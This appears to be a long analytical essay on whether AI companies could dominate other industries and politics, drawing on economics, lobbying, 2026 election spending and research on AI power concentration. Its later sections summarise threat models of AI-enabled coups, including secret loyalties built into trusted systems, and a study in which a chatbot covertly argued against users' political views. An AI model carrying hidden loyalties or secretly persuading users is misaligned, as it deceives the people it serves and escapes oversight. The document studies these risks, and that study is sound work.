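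Suppose households spend $1 billion a year on an industry's products, and each firm has a fifth of its revenue left over to pay its fixed costs. If each firm's fixed costs are $1 million a year, it needs $5 million in sales to break even, and the industry has room for 200 firms. If a monopoly supplier charges each firm an access fee of another $1 million, each firm needs twice the sales, and there is room for only 100. The supplier would have halved the number of firms without directing any of them. A government that capped one of the two fees would achieve little, because the supplier could raise the other.

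In 2026 prices fell instead. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. It also cites data showing that the price of processing text has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. A monopolist might also cut prices if its costs fell, but it would hardly need to cut them in response to a rival.

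### Refusing and rationing access

A supplier can do more immediate harm by refusing to sell. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the paid access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf got Claude back after another AI company, Cognition, bought it in July.

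Scarcity alone can have a similar effect. According to reports that 虎嗅网 collected, Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models around March 2026 because Meta wanted more capacity than Google could supply. If one of the world's richest companies can't buy all the capacity it wants, smaller customers are unlikely to manage it in a shortage.

A supplier can also keep selling but give rivals a slower or less capable service than its own products get. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when this pays for a supplier that sells access to its model and also has an application of its own. In his model it pays when

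α × m × s₁ × (1 − s₁ + s₂) > p × ρ × η / q.

The left side is what the supplier gains by drawing users to its own application. It grows with α, here the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, and with m, the supplier's profit margin on its application. The market shares of the supplier's application and of a typical rival are s₁ and s₂. The right side is the revenue the supplier loses when rivals leave. A rival pays p for access, stays with probability ρ and gets service of quality q. The parameter η measures how strongly worse service drives rivals away.

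With invented values of α = 0.5, m = 1, s₁ = 0.4 and s₂ = 0.1, the gain is 0.14. If p = 0.2 and both ρ and q are 0.8, the loss is 0.10 when η is 0.5, so worse service is profitable. If rivals are twice as ready to leave (η = 1), the loss is 0.20 and worse service is unprofitable. Besanson's model has only one supplier, and he calls his estimates for actual companies illustrative, so the model offers a theory of when to be suspicious but no evidence that any company has worsened its service in this way.

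Besanson thinks keeping the best model for selected customers gives a more lasting advantage, because competition among the ordinary models doesn't reduce it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but restricted access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. Developers can have good reasons for such limits. 龙, relaying reporting by The Information in the August 2026 article *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, says Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks to prevent misuse. But a developer doesn't have to weaken the model it uses inside its own products, so even a sincere safety measure can put customers at a disadvantage.

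### Entering customers' markets

The best-documented way for AI developers to extend their control into other industries in 2026 is to compete with their own customers. In June Anthropic released industry-specific tools that threatened companies selling similar tools built on its models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026). By August the design company Canva, which buys access to AI models, was competing directly with one of Anthropic's applications, according to 龙. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, competes with other coding tools that run on Claude.

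The developer sees which uses of its model are growing and runs the model at cost, while its competitors pay full price. But it can enter a market without controlling it. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have responded by training their own models. Design programs and coding tools are also much closer to an AI developer's existing business than hospitals are. An AI company that wanted to take deposits would need a banking licence and a lot of capital, and one that discovered a drug would still have to run clinical trials.

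### Controlling defaults

A company that controls the screen where customers choose can steer them without turning anyone away. The classic example is Sabre, the airline reservation system that American Airlines built with IBM and later put in travel agencies. Sabre listed American's flights ahead of its competitors' until US regulators banned the practice in 1984. This power belonged to American, which ran the system, rather than to IBM, which had supplied the computers.

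AI assistants could do the same when they recommend a product or choose which model answers a question. Besanson calls this routing bias, and thinks Microsoft limited its own bias by offering a wider range of models from March 2026. Regulators acted on defaults before AI assistants became the main way to search. In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini app, but let it keep paying for placement. So far there is more evidence that companies value default positions than that any AI company has used one to take over another industry.

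AI developers are also exposed to this kind of control. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies selling its models could favour their own models in price, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) argues that power increasingly lies with Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which can profit whichever model a business picks. If that is right, the firm with the best model may not be the one that holds concentrated power in the AI sector.

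### How easily customers can leave

All these routes work less well if customers can go elsewhere, and in 2026 many did. OpenRouter, which passes requests to different models, looked at about 120,000 companies that used Anthropic's tools, OpenAI's or both. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two fell from three quarters at the start of the year to about half in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up*. The head of one sales software company said he was moving work to OpenAI to save money and to depend less on any one developer.

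Customers can also avoid depending on one supplier by using open-weight models. In a September survey of 200 companies, cited by Bloomberg Opinion, these models handled more than a third of the text that businesses processed with AI, up from 23% a year earlier. According to Yeni Şafak, open models handled more than half of the text on the developer platform Vercel in August, but Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers seem to use cheap models for routine work and still pay a lot for the tasks where quality matters most, which is where a supplier would have the most leverage.

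OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology companies, which can switch AI suppliers more easily than a hospital or a ministry. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a customer that switches may have to change its data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills, and models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud company or chip maker. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), a competition policy paper, predicts that such barriers will grow as developers form partnerships with chip and cloud companies. However, software that sends each request to the most suitable model makes switching easier.

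*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds a trade-off when an AI developer merges with one of its customers. The merged firm puts more effort into adapting the model because the customer no longer pays a licence fee, but it can't switch to a newcomer's model if that one would be easier to adapt.

Keeping their own data also protects customers. In 2025 the standard business terms of both Anthropic and OpenAI excluded customers' data from training unless the customer agreed. Large companies have still become more careful. In June 2026 Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rules, according to 虎嗅网. Contracts can also work against customers, since both developers forbid them to use a model's output to build a competing model.

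Antitrust law is a slower check. 龙 expects Anthropic would face large investigations if it withheld its models to hurt competitors. The cases against IBM and Microsoft suggest that the threat of antitrust action can change a supplier's behaviour. But Netscape, whose browser Microsoft had set out to displace, had lost its lead and been acquired before the courts ruled.

### Why too much control could reduce the gains

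The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey doubts that concentrated control of AI would benefit the economy. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that central coordination is good at refining known methods but bad at finding new ones, because nobody knows in advance which experiment will work. He expands the argument in his book *How Progress Ends*.

Frey's evidence is mostly historical. By 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japanese research spending went on improving production processes. Japan fell behind when the most important innovations moved to software. The Soviet Union put the first person in space but missed the computer revolution. In the United States, antitrust action against IBM and AT&T opened markets to newcomers. Frey sees the same danger today in Chinese officials who favour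 politically loyal companies, and in American incumbents that buy stakes in start-ups, restrict where their employees can work next and lobby for rules that keep others out.

Part of the argument is out of date. Frey cited large language models' score of about 5% on ARC, a reasoning test, as a sign that scale wouldn't bring breakthroughs. Large models have since done far better on such tests, and Levent Alpöge used one of them, Claude, to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A very concentrated industry can therefore produce new ideas, at least where a computer can check them. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that score. Hospitals, builders and banks still have to find out what AI is good for in their own work, and fewer will try if they expect their supplier to copy whatever succeeds. A developer that took over its customers' markets could end up with a larger share of a smaller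 gain.

### Influence and command so far

AI developers already have much influence over other industries, because their prices, capacity and new products change what customers can do. The cases that come closest to control are all in technology. Anthropic decided which models Windsurf could offer, and Google decided how much Meta could use Gemini, but neither decided what the other company would build or sell with the models it had. There seems to be no recorded case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI developer deciding what a bank, hospital or manufacturer would produce or whom it would serve.

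That record covers only a short period of intense competition, so it is weak evidence of what a supplier with a lead of several years would do. Such a supplier would probably gain control of coding tools, translation and document drafting first, because most of what customers pay for in those industries comes from the model and the supplier needs no licence to enter them.

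## Whether economic weight becomes political power

An AI company that enters its customers' markets still has to obey the laws of the countries where it sells. But it may try to influence those laws, and governments have reasons to listen because they want its investment, use its products and could one day depend on the taxes it pays. This influence would amount to dominance only if companies could determine what officials decide.

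### Why governments court investors

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account of business power in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies decide whether to build, hire and expand, and no government can order them to. But voters blame the government for unemployment and stagnation. Officials therefore offer tax breaks, roads and subsidies, and consider how business will react before they propose anything. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* quotes Lindblom's observation that an official "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured" to do this. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

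If a new law lowers expected profits, each company invests a little less for its own reasons, and the government suffers the result. Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil". It requires no threats or even agreement among companies.

Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in the German state of Brandenburg. State officials were eager to please Tesla, and to get the factory they took on work that included clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station. But they still applied German planning law. Tesla had to go through environmental hearings and appeals, and the factory opened about eight months late.

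Structural power is hard to test because a bill that officials never draft leaves no record. It also limits legislation without dictating what a law says. A 1978 review of Lindblom's book in The New York Review of Books argued that "domination" is the wrong word for this power, since voters can still control business and each company uses its power separately.

### When a state can still tax capital

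Lindblom's argument seems to imply that a government can't take much from the owners of capital without driving investment away. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) built a formal model and concluded that this is false once the right taxes are in place. Suppose a company can invest $100 and get back $110 a year later, a return of 10%. The government introduces a 50% tax but lets the company deduct whatever it invests. Investing $100 now saves the company $50 in tax, so it puts in only $50 of its own money, and a year later it keeps $55 of the $110. Its return is still 10%, so it has no reason to invest less.

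The danger is that companies will put off investing before the tax starts. If they pay no tax this year but expect the 50% rate next year, investing $100 costs them the full $100 and leaves them with $55 after tax. The government that announced the tax may then have to face voters during the resulting slump. A state can therefore find it very hard to start taxing capital, even if it is free to do so in the long run.

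The evidence suggests that governments depend modestly on business. In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that governments cut corporate taxes when investment was low, especially in economic crises. The cuts were fairly small and depended on who was in office.

### How much leverage AI investment gives

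AI's large share of recent US growth gives officials a reason to keep AI investment going. Weigel (2025) reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on technology, warned in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment could cause a recession. Here an official is making Lindblom's argument himself. But Sacks came to the White House from venture capital, so his background may explain the remark as well as any government dependence on AI investment does.

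AI companies would also find it hard to withhold investment to punish a government, because they are racing one another and a developer that stopped building data centres would fall behind. Tax may not discourage their investment much either. Since 2025 US law has let companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it, which makes the tax close to the one that Przeworski and Wallerstein found harmless to investment.

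Many places have refused the investment. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In Texas and Ohio, where companies are building many of these centres, a Democratic candidate for governor and one for the Senate campaigned on voters' unease about them and beat sitting Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026). Some governments still compete for such projects, as Lindblom would have expected, but voters can blame politicians for high electricity bills as well as for lost jobs.

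### American finance before and after 2008

Finance shows how much political influence a very profitable industry can gain in a working democracy. According to Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, financial firms never earned more than 16% of US corporate profits between 1973 and 1985, but in the 2000s their share reached 41%. Over the same period they got much of what they wanted from Washington. Congress ended the separation of commercial and investment banking in 1999 and a year later exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation. Johnson thought bankers had in effect captured the government, largely because officials had come to believe that whatever helped Wall Street helped the country.

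After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to stop the panic. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. Share prices fell by 7% that day, and four days later the House passed a revised version. This is one of the clearest examples of Lindblom's recoil.

The terms of the rescue fit less well with the idea that bankers were in charge. Culpepper and Reinke compare the United States with Britain in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*. The US Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, got the nine largest banks to accept $125 billion of government capital, including healthy banks that didn't want it. The head of JP Morgan told his board that the money was bad for the bank. The British government also wanted the whole industry to take part, but HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered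 stayed out, so the government put its $111 billion into the two weakest big banks.

American banks spent far more on politics than British ones but did not get the better bailout deal, so lobbying and donations did not decide the terms. Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to what a bank could earn if it refused to take part. HSBC made most of its money outside Britain and could risk angering British regulators. The American banks made most of theirs at home, where regulators could punish them later for refusing. Culpepper adds that American taxpayers shared in some of the recovery because healthy banks took part.

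Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, looks at who had to pay for bank rescues. She argues that banks were strongest when they took no collective action, because governments had to act as long as the banks organised no rescue of their own. Her finding is compatible with Culpepper and Reinke's, since an industry can force a government to step in without being able to choose the terms.

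In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act over heavy opposition from bankers. The act created a consumer protection agency, required yearly stress tests and banned banks from most trading for their own profit. Then public attention moved elsewhere. Banks with at least $50 billion in assets automatically faced the strictest supervision until 2018, when Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023.

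Finance had primacy over American politics but not dominance. For a few days in 2008, Congress had hardly any realistic alternative to rescuing the industry, but officials chose the form and conditions of the rescue, and legislators later imposed rules that the industry had fought.

AI companies would probably have less leverage to secure a bailout in a crash than the banks had. When a big bank fails, people can lose access to their money and other banks may stop lending within days. If an AI developer went bankrupt, its models would still work, and its creditors could sell them to a buyer who would keep them running. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies in October 2026. Politicians might find a bailout harder to refuse if hospitals or payment systems could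 not operate without one company's models.

### When voters pay attention

Bankers did much better in 2000 and 2018 than in 2010, which fits an argument Pepper Culpepper made in a 2011 book. He argued that business tends to win in "quiet politics", when an issue is technical and few voters follow it. Legislators then lose nothing by deferring to lobbyists who know the subject, but they can lose their seats for it once voters care.

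Larger studies of lobbying found similar results. Woll describes research on more than two thousand policy positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, which tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. Another study, of nearly a hundred randomly chosen issues, found almost no relationship between money and policy change, partly because rich groups often fought on both sides. Political influence is still unequal. A study of 1,779 policy questions found that the preferences of affluent citizens had almost twice as much effect as those of business groups, while those of average citizens had little or no effect.

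AI has very quickly become an issue that voters pay attention to. In the NBC exit poll in 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. If Culpepper is right that business has less political influence when voters pay close attention to an issue, AI companies should have found it hard to use money to get the laws they wanted that year.

### Lobbying and expertise

AI companies spend record sums on lobbying, but the sums are small for their size. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic's spending for the quarter equalled 17 minutes of its revenue at the August rate. The $7.5 million in the article's title comes from a watchdog group and is higher than the $5.79 million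 total from the companies' own filings.

Much of the value of lobbying comes from knowledge. A legislator who wants to require safety tests has to know which tests are possible, and many of the people who know work for the developers. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* argues that this reliance leads to rules that also keep out smaller rivals. The article gives little evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House members launched an AI safety group that month, which plans to draw partly on industry contacts when AI systems malfunction.

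The companies' most visible success came on 29 September, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Official scrutiny has continued, with the Federal Trade Commission demanding information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

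### The 2026 midterm elections

AI money funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 election. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its funders include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million. Anthropic had given it $20 million by June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later attributed half of the $80 million the group said it had raised to Anthropic.

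Leading the Future seems to have done better than Public First by number of winners. NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, with two races still undecided, and for ten of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. An Intercept analysis, summarised by HR NEWS, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

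The most expensive fight over AI was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Bores lost, but his defeat is weak evidence that the spending against him worked, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Lasher was also the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg (Fortune, 2026).

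In South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, Leading the Future's allies spent more than $4 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two far-reaching state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's support.

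Winning candidates don't always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. After the Bores race, Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million because employees objected.

Donors may still gain if other candidates see what happened to Bores and decide to stay quiet. A political scientist interviewed in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) expected both networks to use their victories as threats. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily in 2024, and the following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted. But few voters had strong views about cryptocurrency, so it is a better example of quiet politics than AI now is.

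### What happened to the bills

The industry's main goal in Washington was a federal law overriding state AI laws, but it had not secured one by the end of November 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The original version of the leading House bill would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers in several areas. Its Democratic co-author is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

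Opponents of regulation did better at stopping or weakening laws. A Utah bill on AI safety passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". The bill's Republican author later defeated a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). After xAI and the US Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

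Stopping a law is much easier than passing one, because most federal bills need 60 of the 100 senators, a majority in the House and the president's signature. An industry that likes the existing rules can get most of what it wants by keeping 41 senators on its side. That is considerable influence, but it only helps companies that prefer inaction, and AI companies wanted Congress to act against the states. The industry's influence also depends on sympathetic officials. In Utah and Colorado, the federal government applied much of the pressure, and its policy could change with the next president.

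### When governments depend on a supplier

A company whose models run a country's weapons or tax offices could do immediate harm by refusing service. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines AI companies launching the equivalent of a national strike by denying a whole country access to critical applications. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon was about the uses of its models, but the best comparisons so far come from the space industry.

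In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX, to the coast of occupied Crimea. Ukraine wanted it for an attack on Russian ships. A businessman therefore had dominance over one decision, whether a state at war could carry out an operation as planned.

Musk had much less success against a stronger government. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's federal contracts, which the company needed. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, which NASA needed because it was then the only American spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours.

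When a government depends on a supplier for ordinary administration, the supplier tends to keep its contract without gaining control of policy. The state-owned British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over missing money, relying on accounts from Fujitsu's Horizon software. In 2019 a judge found that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, yet the Post Office was still paying Fujitsu in 2025 because it had no replacement ready.

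A government can also compel a supplier. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. But courts limit this power too. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Carvalho expects security fears to draw the largest AI companies into partnerships with the state. In such a partnership, it might be impossible to say which side had captured the other.

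### Public revenue and the resource curse

Carvalho's larger worry is that states may stop needing their citizens. Rulers have always depended on people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If a government spends $10 on a pupil who later pays $15 more in tax, it gains $5. If AI does most of the work and the same pupil later pays only $2 more, the government loses $8, and rulers will keep funding the school only if they care about the pupil or fear the parents' votes. Robots could make soldiers unnecessary too. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

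Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in 2025, which they called "the intelligence curse". They modelled it on the resource curse, the theory that states funded by oil or minerals neglect their people and resist democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries relying heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One of his explanations was that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spending generous, so fewer people demand a say in government.

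Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed in 2011 that growing resource income generally makes a country less democratic. They argued that comparing Norway with Saudi Arabia can mislead because the two countries differed in many ways before anyone found oil. They instead followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and found no such general tendency. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then reexamined the same data and agreed that there was no such effect for most of the period, but found one after the 1970s, when many governments had taken over their oil industries and kept the profits that foreign companies used to take.

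If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harms democracy when rulers control the income from it. The US government doesn't own the leading AI developers, and more than four fifths of its revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and wages. Anthropic's annualised revenue in August 2026 was only a little over 1% of federal revenue, so an AI version of the resource curse can't yet be operating in the United States. It would become a serious possibility if AI replaced most paid work and the state took a large part of the profits.

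The history of oil also counts against the idea that AI companies would rule. Foreign oil companies had the engineers, tankers and customers, but governments still took their oilfields. Oil wealth strengthened whoever controlled the state. Data centres are as hard to move abroad as oil wells, but model parameters are easier to move.

### Persuading voters directly

A company with a popular AI assistant could also try to change what voters think. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

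In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

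The small effect may partly reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. A company could make its assistant raise the subject more often, but users would then be more likely to notice. Open persuasion works far better, but people have to agree to the conversation, and the company's opponents can use the same method. Open persuasion would favour one company much more if that company kept a far more persuasive model for its own use.

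A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election. If one voter in a hundred switches sides, the gap between the candidates changes by two points, and in 2016 Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. A company that tried this would need a very large share of voters as users, and it would have to keep the instruction secret from rivals, researchers and its own staff. OpenAI employees objected so strongly to a legal, public donation that Brockman gave it up, and some of them would surely leak an order to manipulate an election.

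## Whether AI could remove the barriers between spheres

Courts, ministries, laboratories and newsrooms depend, as OpenAI does, on staff who can object, which makes it harder for outsiders to take them over. A railway baron or a banker who wanted a particular verdict could bribe or threaten a judge, but still needed a judge to give it. If AI did the judge's work, someone who controlled the AI might be able to get the verdict without a judge.

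### The argument from replaced roles

The strongest argument that AI differs from earlier leading sectors has five steps:

1. Spheres stay separate partly because each depends on trained people who apply its standards and can refuse orders.
2. AI can do more and more of these people's work.
3. A few companies supply that AI.
4. Whoever controls a supplier can shape how its AI decides.
5. So one actor could shape decisions in courts, ministries, laboratories and newsrooms at once.

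The Watergate affair is a well-known example of refusal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy refused too. The next official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following August.

An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out if it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI does the work of 18 of them, that chance rises to 0.9², or 81%. These figures are only rough, because real officials don't decide independently. One refusal encourages others, and leaders choose loyal people for sensitive jobs. Many judges and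 clerks have also served dictators without complaint, so the need for staff makes such orders harder to carry out but doesn't reliably prevent them.

### Drift, seizure and entrenchment

People who worry that AI could remove these barriers disagree on whether anyone has to intend it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process they call gradual disempowerment, in which nobody seizes power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions need their work. As AI replaces that work, the second kind of influence disappears. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower than its rivals and lose customers, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it.

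People usually correct problems in one sphere through another, as when voters make a government regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this remedy may fail if people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture at the same time. For example, rich companies could pay for media and campaigns that weaken regulation, then use the extra profits to weaken it further.

Gradual disempowerment would resemble one standard, success in competition, replacing the other standards in every sphere. It would not be dominance by a firm, since the heads of AI companies could also lose control of what their companies do.

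*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a person or small group could deliberately use AI to seize power. They could make AI soldiers and officials loyal to one leader, build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, or keep the best capabilities for weapons, hacking and planning to themselves. A traditional coup needs part of the army to join in and most of the rest to stand aside, but plotters with enough AI might need neither.

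Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define the outcome to be avoided by three conditions. AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment could come from what they call human redundancy, when rulers no longer need people as workers, soldiers or officials, or from dependence on a technology that has no remaining alternative.

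Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration requires more than dominance. A firm that dictated court rulings in one country until the next election would be dominant, but it would not meet the definition because voters could still end its control. The definition also excludes drift with nobody in charge.

### What company leaders have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes much the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane those people will be. He fears that a handful of people could one day run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He lists AI companies among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. The companies have the models,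 the expertise and daily contact with millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

Dean Ball (2026) shares Carvalho's worry that rulers may stop needing their citizens. People could then keep voting and still lose their influence. One of Ball's principles is that human institutions should keep the leading role in world affairs. He adds that "no one company or oligopoly" should control the economy or the basic structure of society. His post, *Introducing Intelligence Age*, was the first on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, but it gives his own views and doesn't bind OpenAI.

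These statements show that people close to the technology find the mechanism plausible, but they provide little evidence of how likely it is. Amodei's ranking puts companies last, which suits the AI company he runs. But he also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda, and outsiders could check at least the first promise.

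### Whether AI can do the work of officials

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubt that AI can simply replace a bureaucracy. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, helps people handle a world too complicated for any of them to grasp. All such technologies simplify: a price condenses information about supply and demand into one number, and a census puts very different households into one category. The lost details can matter a lot to somebody. In 19th-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few broad grades, and the owners of the grain elevators profited by mixing just enough good wheat into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

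Officials also have to choose between competing goals, not only carry out orders. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A computer can find the plan with the highest score only after somebody has decided how many army trucks one ambulance is worth. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI can't take over such choices, because there is no agreed way to measure whether it makes them well.

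This is a good reason not to hand the choices to AI, but it doesn't prevent anyone from doing so. Human officials have no agreed measure either. A ministry short of time could let a model set the balance, and critics would struggle to show that the model was wrong.

Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models perform well in common cases by performing worse in rare ones, whereas an official who meets a strange case may rethink the rule. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it hard to maintain that AI can't deal with anything new. But computers could check many of those proofs, and a benefits office has no comparable way to check whether it has treated an unusual family fairly.

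### How fast institutions are adopting it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions plenty of time to adapt. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and the still slower work of changing how organisations use them.

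In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They examined about 50 systems that predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as who will commit a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its success in the tests came from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

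Adoption data from 2026 support half of this prediction. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 62% of Americans said they used it, although only a quarter of users did so every day.

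Replacing people has gone much more slowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), which uses the US Census survey that put business adoption at 18%, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three business functions or fewer. Two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs. But the survey ended in January 2026, before many of the year's advances.

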